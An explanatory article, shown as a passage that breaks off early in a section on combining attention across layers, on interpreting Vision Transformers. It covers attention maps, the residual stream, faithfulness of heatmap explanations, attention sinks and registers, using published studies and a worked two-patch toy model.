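# Interpreting Vision Transformers: attention maps, the residual stream and the limits of heatmap explanations

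## How a Vision Transformer classifies an image

A Vision Transformer (ViT) is a neural network that classifies images using the transformer, an architecture first used for text. It cuts a picture into square patches, turns each patch into a vector and mixes the vectors over a series of layers. It then computes a score for each class, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus", from a single vector after the last layer. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google Research introduced the design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), changing the text architecture as little as they could. Until then, most image classifiers had been convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across the picture and so have the relationship between neighbouring pixels built in. A ViT has very little of this structure built in and must learn it from data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that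 ViTs were a few percentage points less accurate than CNNs when trained only on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, the standard benchmark with 1,000 classes. This disadvantage disappeared when they pre-trained the ViTs on 14 million to 300 million images.

A Vision Transformer learns spatial relations from data, so its architecture alone is not enough to determine which parts of an image matter to a prediction. Interpretation methods instead examine particular quantities inside the network, such as the attention weights used to mix information between patches or the vectors that result. The example here is ViT-B/16, the base-sized model, which uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels and has about 86 million parameters.

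### From pixels to tokens

A 14 by 14 grid divides a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, one for every pixel and colour channel. A learned matrix maps these numbers to a vector, which in this model also happens to have a width of 768. This vector is called a patch token, and it represents the patch as it passes through the network.

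The model then puts one more vector at the front of the sequence, the [CLS] token (short for "class"). Its starting value is a learned constant, the same for every picture. To each of the 197 tokens the model adds a position embedding, another learned vector, which marks the token's place in the grid. With $p_i$ for the pixels of patch $i$ and $e_i$ for its position embedding, the input to the first layer is

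$$x_i^0 = W_{\text{patch}}\,p_i + e_i, \qquad x_{\text{cls}}^0 = c + e_0 .$$

A Vision Transformer loses little accuracy without position information. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues removed the position embeddings from a ViT-B/16, so that the model had no information about the order of the patches, its ImageNet accuracy, measured with five labelled examples per class, fell from 64.2% to 61.4%. Embeddings that encode rows and columns explicitly did no better than the simple learned ones.

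The input size can vary. The same paper reports pre-training at 224 pixels and, by default, fine-tuning at 384, which gives 576 patches. At 384 pixels, a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on 14 million images reached 84.0% accuracy on ImageNet. The figures below are for 224 pixels.

### What happens inside a block

The 197 vectors pass through 12 blocks of identical form. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes every token separately. Both layers add their output to the vector they started from:

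$$x'_i = x_i + \text{Attn}_i\big(\text{LN}(x_1),\ldots,\text{LN}(x_{197})\big), \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = x'_i + \text{MLP}\big(\text{LN}(x'_i)\big).$$

LN is layer normalisation. It rescales a vector so that its 768 entries have mean 0 and variance 1, then applies a learned gain $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$ to each entry:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta .$$

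Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the entries of $x$, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

The attention layer consists of 12 heads, which run side by side with separate weights. A head multiplies each normalised token $u_i = \text{LN}(x_i)$ by three matrices and obtains a query, a key and a value, all of width 768/12 = 64:

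$$q_i = W_Q u_i, \qquad k_i = W_K u_i, \qquad v_i = W_V u_i .$$

The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for the pair. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1 for each receiving token $i$:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\!\big(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{64}\big)}{\sum_{m}\exp\!\big(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{64}\big)} .$$

The head averages the value vectors with these weights, and an output matrix brings the average back to width 768:

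$$a_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j .$$

The usual code for this step joins the outputs of all 12 heads end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study of small language models, showed that multiplying each head's output by its own slice of that matrix and summing the results is equivalent. The heads in a layer therefore work independently, and their outputs add together. This form also separates two things a head does. The weights $A$, which are all that an attention map shows, determine which tokens information comes from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information moves and in what form it arrives.

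In text generators, a mask keeps each word from attending to later words. Joseph points out in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* that a ViT has no such mask, so every patch can draw on every other patch and the direction in which information flows is harder to establish. For a single image, one head has 197 × 197 = 38,809 attention weights, and the model's 144 heads have about 5.6 million. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image these weights reach. In the lowest layers, some heads already attended to most of the image while others stayed close to the starting patch, and in the second half of the network most heads attended widely. A patch token in a late block still has its place in the grid, but its vector may hold information from anywhere in the image.

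The MLP is simpler. It expands a token from 768 to 3,072 entries, applies a curved function to each and projects back to 768:

$$\text{MLP}(u) = W_2\,\text{GELU}(W_1 u + b_1) + b_2, \qquad \text{GELU}(t) = t\,\Phi(t),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to about zero. Since the MLP sees one token at a time, attention is the only route by which a patch can influence the [CLS] token.

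### The residual stream

Every layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it. Elhage and colleagues call this vector the residual stream. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to a 2020 text by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. Both papers are about language models, but the idea depends only on additive updates, which a ViT also uses. A layer reads from the stream through its input matrices and writes its output back by addition. That output stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding the opposite.

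For the [CLS] token of ViT-B/16 the whole history fits on one line. With $a^{b,h}$ for the output of head $h$ in block $b$ and $m^b$ for the output of that block's MLP,

$$x_{\text{cls}}^{12} = x_{\text{cls}}^{0} + \sum_{b=1}^{12}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{12} a_{\text{cls}}^{b,h} + m_{\text{cls}}^{b}\Big).$$

After the last block, the [CLS] vector is a sum of 157 vectors (leaving aside constant offsets in the attention layers): the starting value, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. The starting value contains nothing about the photograph, so everything specific to the photograph reached [CLS] through the heads. Because the [CLS] vector is a sum, a class score can also be split into parts.

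The individual parts of the residual stream are hard to interpret. Elhage and colleagues note that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and ViT-B/16 has exactly this ratio. By the end of block 12, 36,864 MLP neurons have written into a space of 768 dimensions. There is also no reason to expect a single coordinate, such as coordinate 300, to mean something by itself, because, apart from the normalisation layers, one could rotate the entire stream, adjust the matrices that read from or write to it to match, and get the same predictions.

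### The vector that the classifier reads

After block 12 the model normalises the [CLS] vector and multiplies it by a matrix with one row $w_k$ of 768 numbers for each of the 1,000 classes:

$$\text{logit}_k = w_k \cdot \text{LN}(x_{\text{cls}}^{12}) + b_k, \qquad P(k) = \frac{\exp(\text{logit}_k)}{\sum_{m=1}^{1000}\exp(\text{logit}_m)} .$$

A logit is a class's raw score, and the softmax turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities. The score for "tabby cat" rises with the match between the final [CLS] vector and the "tabby cat" row of the matrix, so Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, treat each row as a class prototype. The original ViT has a small extra layer here during pre-training, which fine-tuning replaces with the single linear layer above.

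Because the classifier reads only the final [CLS] vector, the attention layer of block 12 is the last place where [CLS] can take anything from the patch tokens. The changes that this layer and the following MLP make to the patch tokens themselves cannot affect the logits. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) likewise observes from the equations that with a [CLS] readout the last layer needs only the attention distribution of the [CLS] token. In ViT-B/16 that is 2,364 of the 465,708 attention weights that block 12 computes. A heatmap made from the final patch vectors would therefore show vectors that the classifier never reads.

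Vilas and colleagues found results consistent with this architecture. They checked how often the class prediction in a token's residual stream matched the prediction in the output of the layer that had just written to it. In the 12-block models with a [CLS] readout, the influence of the MLPs peaked in block 11, the last block whose MLP can still change what [CLS] picks up from the patches. In a variant that averages the patch tokens, it peaked in block 12.

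That variant drops [CLS] and feeds the classifier the mean of the 196 final patch vectors, which is called global average pooling. Every patch token then affects the classification through the last layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues first got very poor results with pooling, traced the problem to the learning rate, and after correcting it found pooling about as accurate as [CLS]. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) also reports similar performance and prefers pooling because it saves memory on Google's chips. *Better plain ViT baselines for ImageNet-1k* (Beyer, Zhai and Kolesnikov, 2022) reports a clearer gap. Its small ViT reached 76.5% on ImageNet with pooling and 75.0% with [CLS] after 90 passes through the training data, and 80.0% against 78.2% after 300. Some of that gap may come from tuning, since the two readouts need different learning rates.

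Both designs remain in use. *Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling* (2025) lists CeiT and T2T-ViT among the later models with a class token, and Swin Transformer and CPVT among those that use global average pooling. Anyone who applies an explanation method to a ViT has to know which design the model uses, because a method that starts from the attention of [CLS] can't be used on a model without that token.

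### What an explanation can be about

Someone who asks why a network classified a photograph as a cat may want to know where in the picture the evidence is, what the network recognised there, or how it computed the score step by step. Most heatmaps address only the first question.

In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) examine a CNN's correct classification of a bird, a Northern Flicker. The heatmap marks the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but doesn't show whether colour or shape decided the prediction, or how much the head counted relative to the feathers. When they traced the relevance through individual channels of the network, the most relevant feature was a dotted texture that belongs to the bird's torso, though the names of such features are their own interpretation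 of sample images. In another example, the heatmaps for three portraits all mark the region around the eyes, so the location cannot explain why the model assigned the three people to different age groups (3–7, 25–32 and over 60).

Explanations based on image content can also be quantitative. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) describes an image of an ox that a CNN misclassified as a dalmatian, and attributes more than half of the dalmatian logit to the concept "spotted". This attribution doesn't explain how the network computed the logit. Elhage and colleagues compare explaining a network's computation to reverse-engineering a compiled program into readable source code. For a ViT, such an explanation would have to identify which heads carry information about the spots from the patches to [CLS], which blocks they do this in, and which layers turn that information into a score for "dalmatian".

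### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation of any of these can be convincing and wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. They wrote about language models, but their definitions don't depend on text. They worry about a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the model reached its forecast. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

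*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines a plausible explanation as one that convincingly supports the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct or the explanation is faithful.

People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model by looking at it because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, if they understood the model, they would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be helpful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever a text classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because the nicer-looking explanations go with the correct answers, but they would learn nothing about how the classifier works. Similarly, a heatmap that highlights the animal in every photograph looks right to a viewer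 even if the network relied on the grass.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property. Any explanation simplifies, so some input will always expose a mismatch, and it is more useful to establish how faithful a method is for a given model, task or set of inputs. They note that a heatmap with one score per region can be faithful only on the assumption that regions contribute independently of each other, an assumption they report without endorsing. A ViT does not strictly meet it, because attention weights add up to 1, so a higher score for one patch lowers the weights of all the others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring faithfulness an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks and models.

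### A model small enough to check by hand

Explanations of ViT-B/16 are hard to check partly because the model has 86 million parameters. A toy model with invented numbers keeps the attention step, the additive residual stream and the [CLS] readout, and is small enough to work through by hand.

The toy model takes an image of two patches, one showing a cat's face and the other sky. It has a two-dimensional residual stream and a single attention head, with no MLP or layer normalisation, and its output matrix is the identity. The first coordinate of the final [CLS] vector is the logit for "cat" and the second is the logit for "dog". [CLS] starts at (0, 0) and attends to the three tokens as follows.

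| Token | Attention weight from [CLS] | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Face patch | 0.2 | (5, 1) | (1.00, 0.20) |
| Sky patch | 0.7 | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.14, 0.14) |

In a real model, the weights would come from queries and keys. Scores of 0, 0.69 and 1.95 before the softmax would produce these weights, because their exponentials are in the ratio 1:2:7. The face patch has a long value vector that points mostly towards "cat", and the sky patch has a short one that favours neither animal. Any information these two patches take from other tokens would not affect the classification, because there is no later attention layer to pass it on.

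The head adds its weighted average to the starting vector:

$$x_{\text{cls}} = (0,0) + 0.1\,(0,0) + 0.2\,(5,1) + 0.7\,(0.2,0.2) = (1.14,\ 0.34).$$

The cat logit is 1.14 and the dog logit is 0.34. The softmax turns these into probabilities of about 69% for "cat" and 31% for "dog".

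## Attention weights from a single layer

A ViT computes attention weights every time it classifies an image. Plotting these weights over the image gives an attention map, which is commonly used to show what the network responded to. In the toy model, most of the cat logit comes from the face patch, but the map would show a bright sky and a dim cat because [CLS] gives 0.7 of its attention to the sky patch and only 0.2 to the face patch.

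### How to make an attention map

To make a map for ViT-B/16, one chooses a block $b$ and a head $h$ and takes the head's attention matrix, which has 197 rows and 197 columns. The [CLS] row holds the weights with which [CLS] averages the value vectors of all tokens. Its first entry is the attention that [CLS] gives to itself. This entry corresponds to no place in the picture, so the plotting code drops it. The other 196 weights fill a 14 by 14 grid in the order of the patches:

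$$M^{b,h}_{r,c} = A^{b,h}_{\text{cls},\,14(r-1)+c}, \qquad r,c = 1,\ldots,14 .$$

Interpolation enlarges the grid to 224 by 224 pixels, and a colour scale turns it into a picture. The result looks smooth, but it contains only one number for each square of 16 by 16 pixels.

The colour scale usually runs from the smallest weight in the grid to the largest, which hides how much attention the patches received in total. A head that puts 0.95 of its weight on [CLS] and spreads the remaining 0.05 over the patches can produce as vivid a map as a head that assigns all its weight to the patches. If one patch has a much larger weight than the others, the rest of the map is almost black.

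The attention map most often shown is the average over the 12 heads of the last block. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) defines it this way. For Swin and PVT, which have no [CLS] token, the paper averages over all query tokens as well as the heads. The resulting map shows how much attention each patch receives from the whole image rather than from [CLS].

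### Which layer and which head

ViT-B/16 produces 144 [CLS] attention maps for every photograph. The last block is the natural choice because [CLS] receives information from the patches there for the last time. By then, however, a patch token may hold information from anywhere in the image, so a bright square may not mean that the pixels under it mattered. Patch tokens in an early block represent their own pixels more closely, but the information gathered by [CLS] there passes through many more layers before it reaches the classifier.

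The choice of layer can also change which tokens dominate. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) recorded which token drew the most attention at each depth of three large ViTs. It was [CLS] in the early layers and one of a few patches in the deeper layers. A token that draws a disproportionate share of attention from many other tokens is called an attention sink, and it appears as a bright vertical stripe in an attention matrix.

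Heads within one layer differ just as much. In one of the three models, some heads had a sink for nearly 80% of the images while heads next to them never had one. Two people who choose different heads from the same layer could therefore show very different maps for the same prediction.

Averaging attention weights across heads avoids having to choose one head, but it gives every head equal weight. If one head gives 0.60 of its attention to a patch and the other eleven give it 0.005 each, the average is about 0.055, which mostly hides the first head's strong attention to that patch. The average also doesn't reflect how much each head's output affects the class score. A head with large weights on the sky counts as much as any other, even if the output it adds to the residual stream is close to zero.

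### What the weights leave out

An attention map shows the proportions in which a head mixes value vectors. It contains nothing about the vectors themselves. Ignoring layer normalisation and all later layers, token $j$ adds the following amount to the logit of class $k$ through one head:

$$\text{contribution}_{j,k} = A_{\text{cls},j}\,\big(w_k \cdot W_O v_j\big).$$

The attention map shows each patch's attention weight but not the effect of its value vector on the logits. In the toy model, the sky patch adds 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 to the cat logit, and the face patch adds 0.2 × 5 = 1.0. The face therefore accounts for 88% of the cat logit with only a fifth of the attention. The sky also adds 0.14 to the dog logit, so it doesn't change the difference between the two logits. Replacing the sky's value vector with zeros would reduce the logits to 1.00 for cat and 0.20 for dog, but the probabilities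 would still be 69% and 31%.

Changing the value vectors can reverse the prediction without changing the attention map. If the sky patch had the value vector (0.2, 3.0), the dog logit would rise from 0.34 to 2.30, and the model would predict "dog" with a probability of about 76%.

The formula for $M^{b,h}$ also has no term for the class, so the map offered as an explanation of "cat" is the same as the map for "dog" and for the other 998 classes of ImageNet. The formula leaves out the MLPs too, which process the [CLS] vector after every attention layer. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, call it "myopic" to reduce a self-attention head to its attention scores, and note that this practice ignores all the other layers of the network.

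The large weight on the sky still affects the toy model's output, because it weakens the evidence from the face. Attention weights add up to 1, so more weight on the sky leaves less for the other patches. If a mask blocked the sky patch before the softmax, the remaining weights would become 1/3 for [CLS] and 2/3 for the face. The logits would be 3.33 and 0.67, and the probability of "cat" would rise from 69% to about 94%. A viewer who sees a bright sky on the map and concludes that the model used it as evidence for "cat" is wrong, since attention to the sky lowers that probability.

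### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers in language processing debated whether attention weights explain a model's predictions before ViTs existed. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) examined whether the weights in text models agreed with other measures of a word's importance, and whether different weights would have changed the predictions.

To test whether attention weights agreed with other measures, they compared them with gradients and with a leave-one-out test, which deletes a word and records how much the output changes. To test whether different weights would matter, they shuffled the weights at random, then searched for "adversarial" weights that were as different as possible from the original ones but left the output almost unchanged. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarizes their answer to both questions as largely no.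 If two very different sets of weights produce the same output, it is hard to argue that the set the model computed explains that output.

The same construction works in the toy model. Moving the sky's entire weight of 0.7 to [CLS], which has a zero value vector, gives logits of 1.00 and 0.20. The probabilities remain 69% and 31%, but the face is now the brightest patch on the map. By contrast, swapping the two patches' weights, so that the face gets 0.7 and the sky 0.2, raises the probability of "cat" to about 94%. The prediction therefore depends on the attention weights, but the size of a patch's weight does not show how important the patch is.

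In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected to how Jain and Wallace obtained their alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights directly, without changing the parameters that compute them. In a trained network, the weights come from queries and keys, and the same parameters have to work for every input. Moving the sky's 0.7 to [CLS] in a real ViT would require changing the queries or keys, which would probably change other weights too. Writing down an alternative set of weights therefore doesn't show that the model could have computed it.

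Bibal and colleagues (2022) took a middle position in their review of the debate. According to the summary in *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025), they held that attention may not be *the* explanation of a model's behaviour but can still be *an* explanation. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. On that view, attention maps may reveal more about some models' predictions than about others'.

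In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested heatmaps on a ViT-based classifier of breast MRI scans. They removed image patches in the order of importance given by each heatmap, blocking all attention to each removed patch, and recorded the model's confidence as they went. A lower average confidence means the heatmap found patches that mattered. Last-layer attention gave 0.407, clearly better than the 0.512 for random order. The two best class-specific methods, which use gradients, reached 0.336.

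Much of that advantage came from the gradient-based heatmaps being class-specific. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged them over all classes, making them no more class-specific than an attention map, the two methods scored 0.409 and 0.475. This suggests that class information is the main thing attention maps lack, but the evidence comes from a single medical task on which the model was right only 57% of the time.

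### Filtering attention statistically

Ayyar and colleagues accept that raw attention maps are noisy and try to keep only the informative weights. Their method isn't single-layer, because it first multiplies each head's attention matrices across the 12 layers, but the filter that follows works on any set of attention weights. For each head, the filter sets values of at least $\mu_h + K\sigma_h$ to 1 and the rest to 0, where $\mu_h$ and $\sigma_h$ are the mean and standard deviation of the head's values and the constant $K$ sets how unusual a value must be to be kept. The final map adds up the filtered heads, each multiplied by its largest value before filtering. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the image therefore no longer dilutes the heads with clear peaks. A class-specific variant multiplies every attention weight by the gradient of the class score before combining the layers.

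They tested the method on photographs of Mexican buildings, with recordings of people's gaze, and on SALICON, a set of everyday scenes in which people had pointed a mouse at what they were looking at. Filtering raised the maps' correlation with human attention from 0.41 to 0.45 on the buildings and from 0.55 to 0.60 on the scenes. It helped less when the researchers deleted the highlighted pixels to see how the prediction changed. The score (lower is better) improved from 0.345 to 0.323 on the buildings and barely changed on the scenes, from 0.324 to 0.323. Adding the class gradient lowered the score on the buildings to 0.282, a larger improvement than filtering had produced.

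Ayyar and colleagues conclude that attention could serve as a reliable explanation. Their results for the filter alone support the narrower claim that the maps became more plausible and at most slightly more faithful, because the filter keeps unusually large weights and has no access to the value vectors. In the toy model, with $K = 1$, the threshold for the three weights 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 is about 0.60, so the filter would keep the sky and delete the face.

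### Background patches that draw heavy attention

The toy model's bright sky has a close counterpart in real networks. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed isolated bright spots in the attention maps of several ViTs, often on plain background. At the network's output, the patch tokens at these spots had vectors about ten times as long as those of the other tokens. A vector's length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

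"Vision Transformers Need Registers" mainly studies DINOv2, a family of ViTs that learn from images without labels. In the largest version, which has 40 layers, most patch tokens had norms between 0 and 100, and 2.37% had norms above 150. These high-norm tokens began to stand out around layer 15 and first appeared after about a third of training. Among six sizes of the model, only the three largest had them.

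High-norm tokens also appear in supervised models. Darcet and colleagues found them in DeiT-III, a plain ViT classifier trained on class labels, and in OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with captions. The exception was DINO, the 2021 predecessor of DINOv2, which had been much praised for its clean attention maps. Baxevanakis and colleagues later repeated the study with publicly released models and added smaller models.

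| Model family | Learns from | Darcet and colleagues | Baxevanakis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | Class labels | High-norm tokens in the base and large models | Also in the small model |
| OpenCLIP | Images with captions | In the base and large models | In the base model too, about as many as in a much larger one or more |
| DINOv2 | Images only | In the three largest of six sizes | In the largest model, not in the base model |
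| DINO | Images only | None | None |

Size alone therefore does not explain the phenomenon. In the large version of DINOv2, the replication by Baxevanakis and colleagues also found patches that drew heavy attention from [CLS] although their norms were not unusual, so a bright spot on an attention map is not always a high-norm token. The original study had treated the two as the same.

Darcet and colleagues then looked at where the high-norm tokens were and what information they held. They compared each patch with its four neighbours after the patch embedding, before any attention. Patches that later became high-norm tokens were very similar to their neighbours, as patches of clear sky or blank wall would be, so the model loses little information if it discards the content of one.

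A linear probe is a simple linear model trained to predict a property from a token's vector. If it succeeds, the vector contains that information in an easily readable form. A probe for a token's position in the image was right for 41.7% of ordinary tokens and 22.8% of high-norm tokens, with average errors of 0.79 and 5.09. A probe that reconstructed the patch's pixels also did worse on high-norm tokens.

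Probes for the content of the whole image gave the opposite result. Darcet and colleagues picked one patch token at random from each image and trained a classifier on that token alone. On a data set of aircraft types, accuracy was 17.1% with an ordinary token, 79.1% with a high-norm token and 87.3% with [CLS]. On ImageNet the difference between ordinary and high-norm tokens was much smaller, 65.8% against 69.0%. They concluded that the model recognises patches with little useful content, discards that content and reuses the tokens to store information about the whole image.

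The replication supports most of this account. In the largest DINOv2, Baxevanakis and colleagues measured 50.0% accuracy on ImageNet from an ordinary token and 68.3% from a high-norm token. In a medium-sized DeiT-III, the figures were 69.2% and 79.0%. The loss of position information was less general. In that DeiT-III model, the position probe was right almost as often for high-norm tokens (7.1%) as for ordinary ones (7.5%). Probes can show that a token contains information, but not that [CLS] or any later layer uses it.

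### Registers

If the model needs somewhere to store global information, extra tokens can serve that purpose. Darcet and colleagues added such tokens, called registers, to the input. Like [CLS], registers have learned starting values that are the same for every image. They pass through all the blocks with the other tokens, and the model discards them at the end. In models trained with registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared. One register was enough to remove the visible bright spots, but the researchers used four in most experiments.

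Adding registers hardly changed classification accuracy. With linear classifiers trained on top of the finished networks, DeiT-III scored 84.7% on ImageNet with and without registers, while DINOv2 rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. Registers made more difference to a method that searches for objects in the patch tokens without labels. With DINOv2, the share of images in which the method located an object correctly rose from 35.3% to 55.4% on one benchmark, but with OpenCLIP it fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%.

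Registers of this kind require retraining the whole network. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, avoided retraining by working out how the high-norm tokens arise. They tracked the largest patch norm through the layers of an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 on 1,000 images. The norm jumped at the MLP of layer 6, after which [CLS] attended heavily to single patches. Fewer than ten of that MLP's neurons had consistently high activations at the affected patches, and these neurons were active at all the high-norm positions in an image. Jiang and colleagues call them register neurons.

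The researchers then tested whether these neurons determine where the high-norm tokens appear. For each register neuron, they copied its highest activation in the image to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero at every other patch. The high norm moved to the chosen patch, and the attention of [CLS] moved with it. They could also arrange the high-norm tokens in the shape of a heart. Intervening on randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

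Jiang and colleagues added a register to a trained model without retraining it. They added one token of zeros to the input and moved the high activations there, outside the image. This removed the bright background spots from the attention maps, and ImageNet accuracy, measured by comparing each image with the class names, stayed at 71.3%. When the neurons that produce these activations, called register neurons, were set to zero and the activations were not moved elsewhere, accuracy fell by about 20%. The model therefore needs the high-norm tokens, but they do not have to be in their usual positions.

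The experiment is also relevant to the dispute about attention. Jain and Wallace had replaced the attention weights by hand, whereas these researchers changed a few neurons and let the network compute new weights with its own queries and keys. The attention map changed a great deal while accuracy stayed the same. This doesn't fully answer Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection, because the network would not have produced the altered activations by itself. But it shows that a bright spot on a background patch can move elsewhere without reducing accuracy, so its location is weak evidence of which parts of the image the model relied on.

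### What an attention sink does

An attention sink may store global information, but it can also let a head have almost no effect. The softmax forces each head's attention weights to sum to 1, even for an image where the head has nothing useful to add. If the head puts nearly all its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, its output is also close to zero and barely changes the residual stream.

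Fesser and colleagues separate these two cases. In a "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing, the sink has a tiny value vector. In a broadcast, the sink has a value vector of normal length, and the head adds roughly the same vector to every token that attends to the sink. The attention maps look alike in both cases.

A short calculation shows that a strong sink can only switch a head off if its value vector is short. Suppose that token $i$ gives the sink $s$ a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$, that the head's output $o_i$ has a length of at most $\delta$, and that no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$, with all vectors measured in the same space. The sink's part of the output is $o_i$ minus the parts that come from the other tokens, whose weights add up to at most $\epsilon$. Therefore

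$$(1-\epsilon)\,\|v_s\| \;\le\; \|o_i\| + \epsilon V_{\max} \;\le\; \delta + \epsilon V_{\max}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta+\epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}.$$

As the sink takes more of the attention and the output shrinks, the bound on $\|v_s\|$ goes to zero.

Measurements on the largest DINOv2 model showed both kinds of sink. One group, mostly in the early and middle layers, had value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual, while another group, in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length. By this measure, the toy model's sky patch resembles a no-op sink, since its value vector has a length of 0.28, compared with 5.10 for the face patch.

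Interventions confirmed that the two groups of sinks do different things. For sinks with short value vectors, setting the value vector to zero made little difference to the final patch tokens, but blocking attention to the sink disrupted them. Similarly, in the toy model, replacing the sky's value vector with zero left the probabilities unchanged, while masking the sky raised "cat" from 69% to 94%. For broadcast sinks, both interventions changed the final tokens substantially.

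When Fesser and colleagues replaced the value vector of a broadcast sink with that of a sink from a different photograph, the change was much smaller than when they inserted an ordinary value vector. In the heads they tested, the sink appears to add much the same vector whatever the image shows, which complicates the idea that broadcast sinks store a summary of the image. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, likewise describes the activations of sink patches as relatively stable across inputs and compares them to constant bias terms. The probes had found image-specific information in high-norm tokens, so either other heads use this information or it is not used much.

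### Whether a cleaner map is more faithful

Registers make attention maps look better, and the usual measurements mainly capture that change in appearance. Jiang and colleagues turned the average last-layer map into an outline of the object and compared it with outlines drawn by people, which tests how plausible the map is. For OpenCLIP, the overlap rose from 34.7% to 40.0% with the added register, while the share of correctly labelled pixels fell from 76.0% to 74.2%. For DINOv2, the overlap barely changed, from 38.3% to 38.9%, and a DINOv2 trained with registers reached only 33.9%.

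Removing the bright spots does not ensure that the remaining highlights lie on the object. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) scored each patch by how closely its final vector aligned with the final [CLS] vector. People use this score to make heatmaps similar to attention maps, though it is not an attention weight. In an ordinary ViT, the highest-scoring patch lay inside the box around the labelled object in 42.7% of images. With registers, the high norms were gone, but the figure was 41.5%. A ResNet, a standard CNN, reached 68.4%.

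Shi and colleagues then covered parts of the input images to a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels. Covering the highest-scoring half of the patches did not reduce accuracy, while covering low-scoring patches reduced it sharply. They attribute this to information about the object spreading into background tokens during processing, making these tokens resemble [CLS] even though their own pixels are dispensable. The masking test shows that the classifier mostly doesn't depend on the background, although a heatmap of the scores would suggest that it does.

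Work on vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, supports the same conclusion. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that when a sink among the image tokens was removed, its attention returned to a sink among the text tokens rather than moving to the object in question. The attention map changed, but the answers stayed nearly the same. These models are not classifiers, but the finding suggests that a change in the attention map does not necessarily mean a change in the model's reasoning.

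A register can make a map more faithful when the sink it replaces contributes nothing. Suppose a register in the toy model takes over all of the sky patch's attention weight (0.7) and its value vector (0.2, 0.2). The logits remain 1.14 and 0.34. The map leaves out the register, so it now shows a bright face, and most of the cat logit does come from the face.

The same clean map would be misleading if the register's value vector were (0.2, 3.0). The model would then answer "dog" because of the register, but the map would still show only the cat's face. Fesser and colleagues found that registers in real models can be of either kind. In a DINOv2 with registers, most register sinks had short value vectors, but a smaller group had vectors of normal length and added a shared vector to the other tokens. Checking whether a clean map omits something that affects the prediction therefore requires the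 value vectors as well as the attention weights.

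## Attention combined across layers

Even the value vectors don't show which part of the photograph an attention weight refers to. A patch token in a late block may hold content from anywhere in the image, so some of the 0.7 attention weight from [CLS] to the sky token may be attention to content from the face.

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) estimates how much of this mixing occurs in a text model. After the first layer, the original token accounted for a median of 30.6% of the vector at its own position. It was still the largest contributor at every position in the first three layers, but in the last two layers another token contributed more at 30% of positions.

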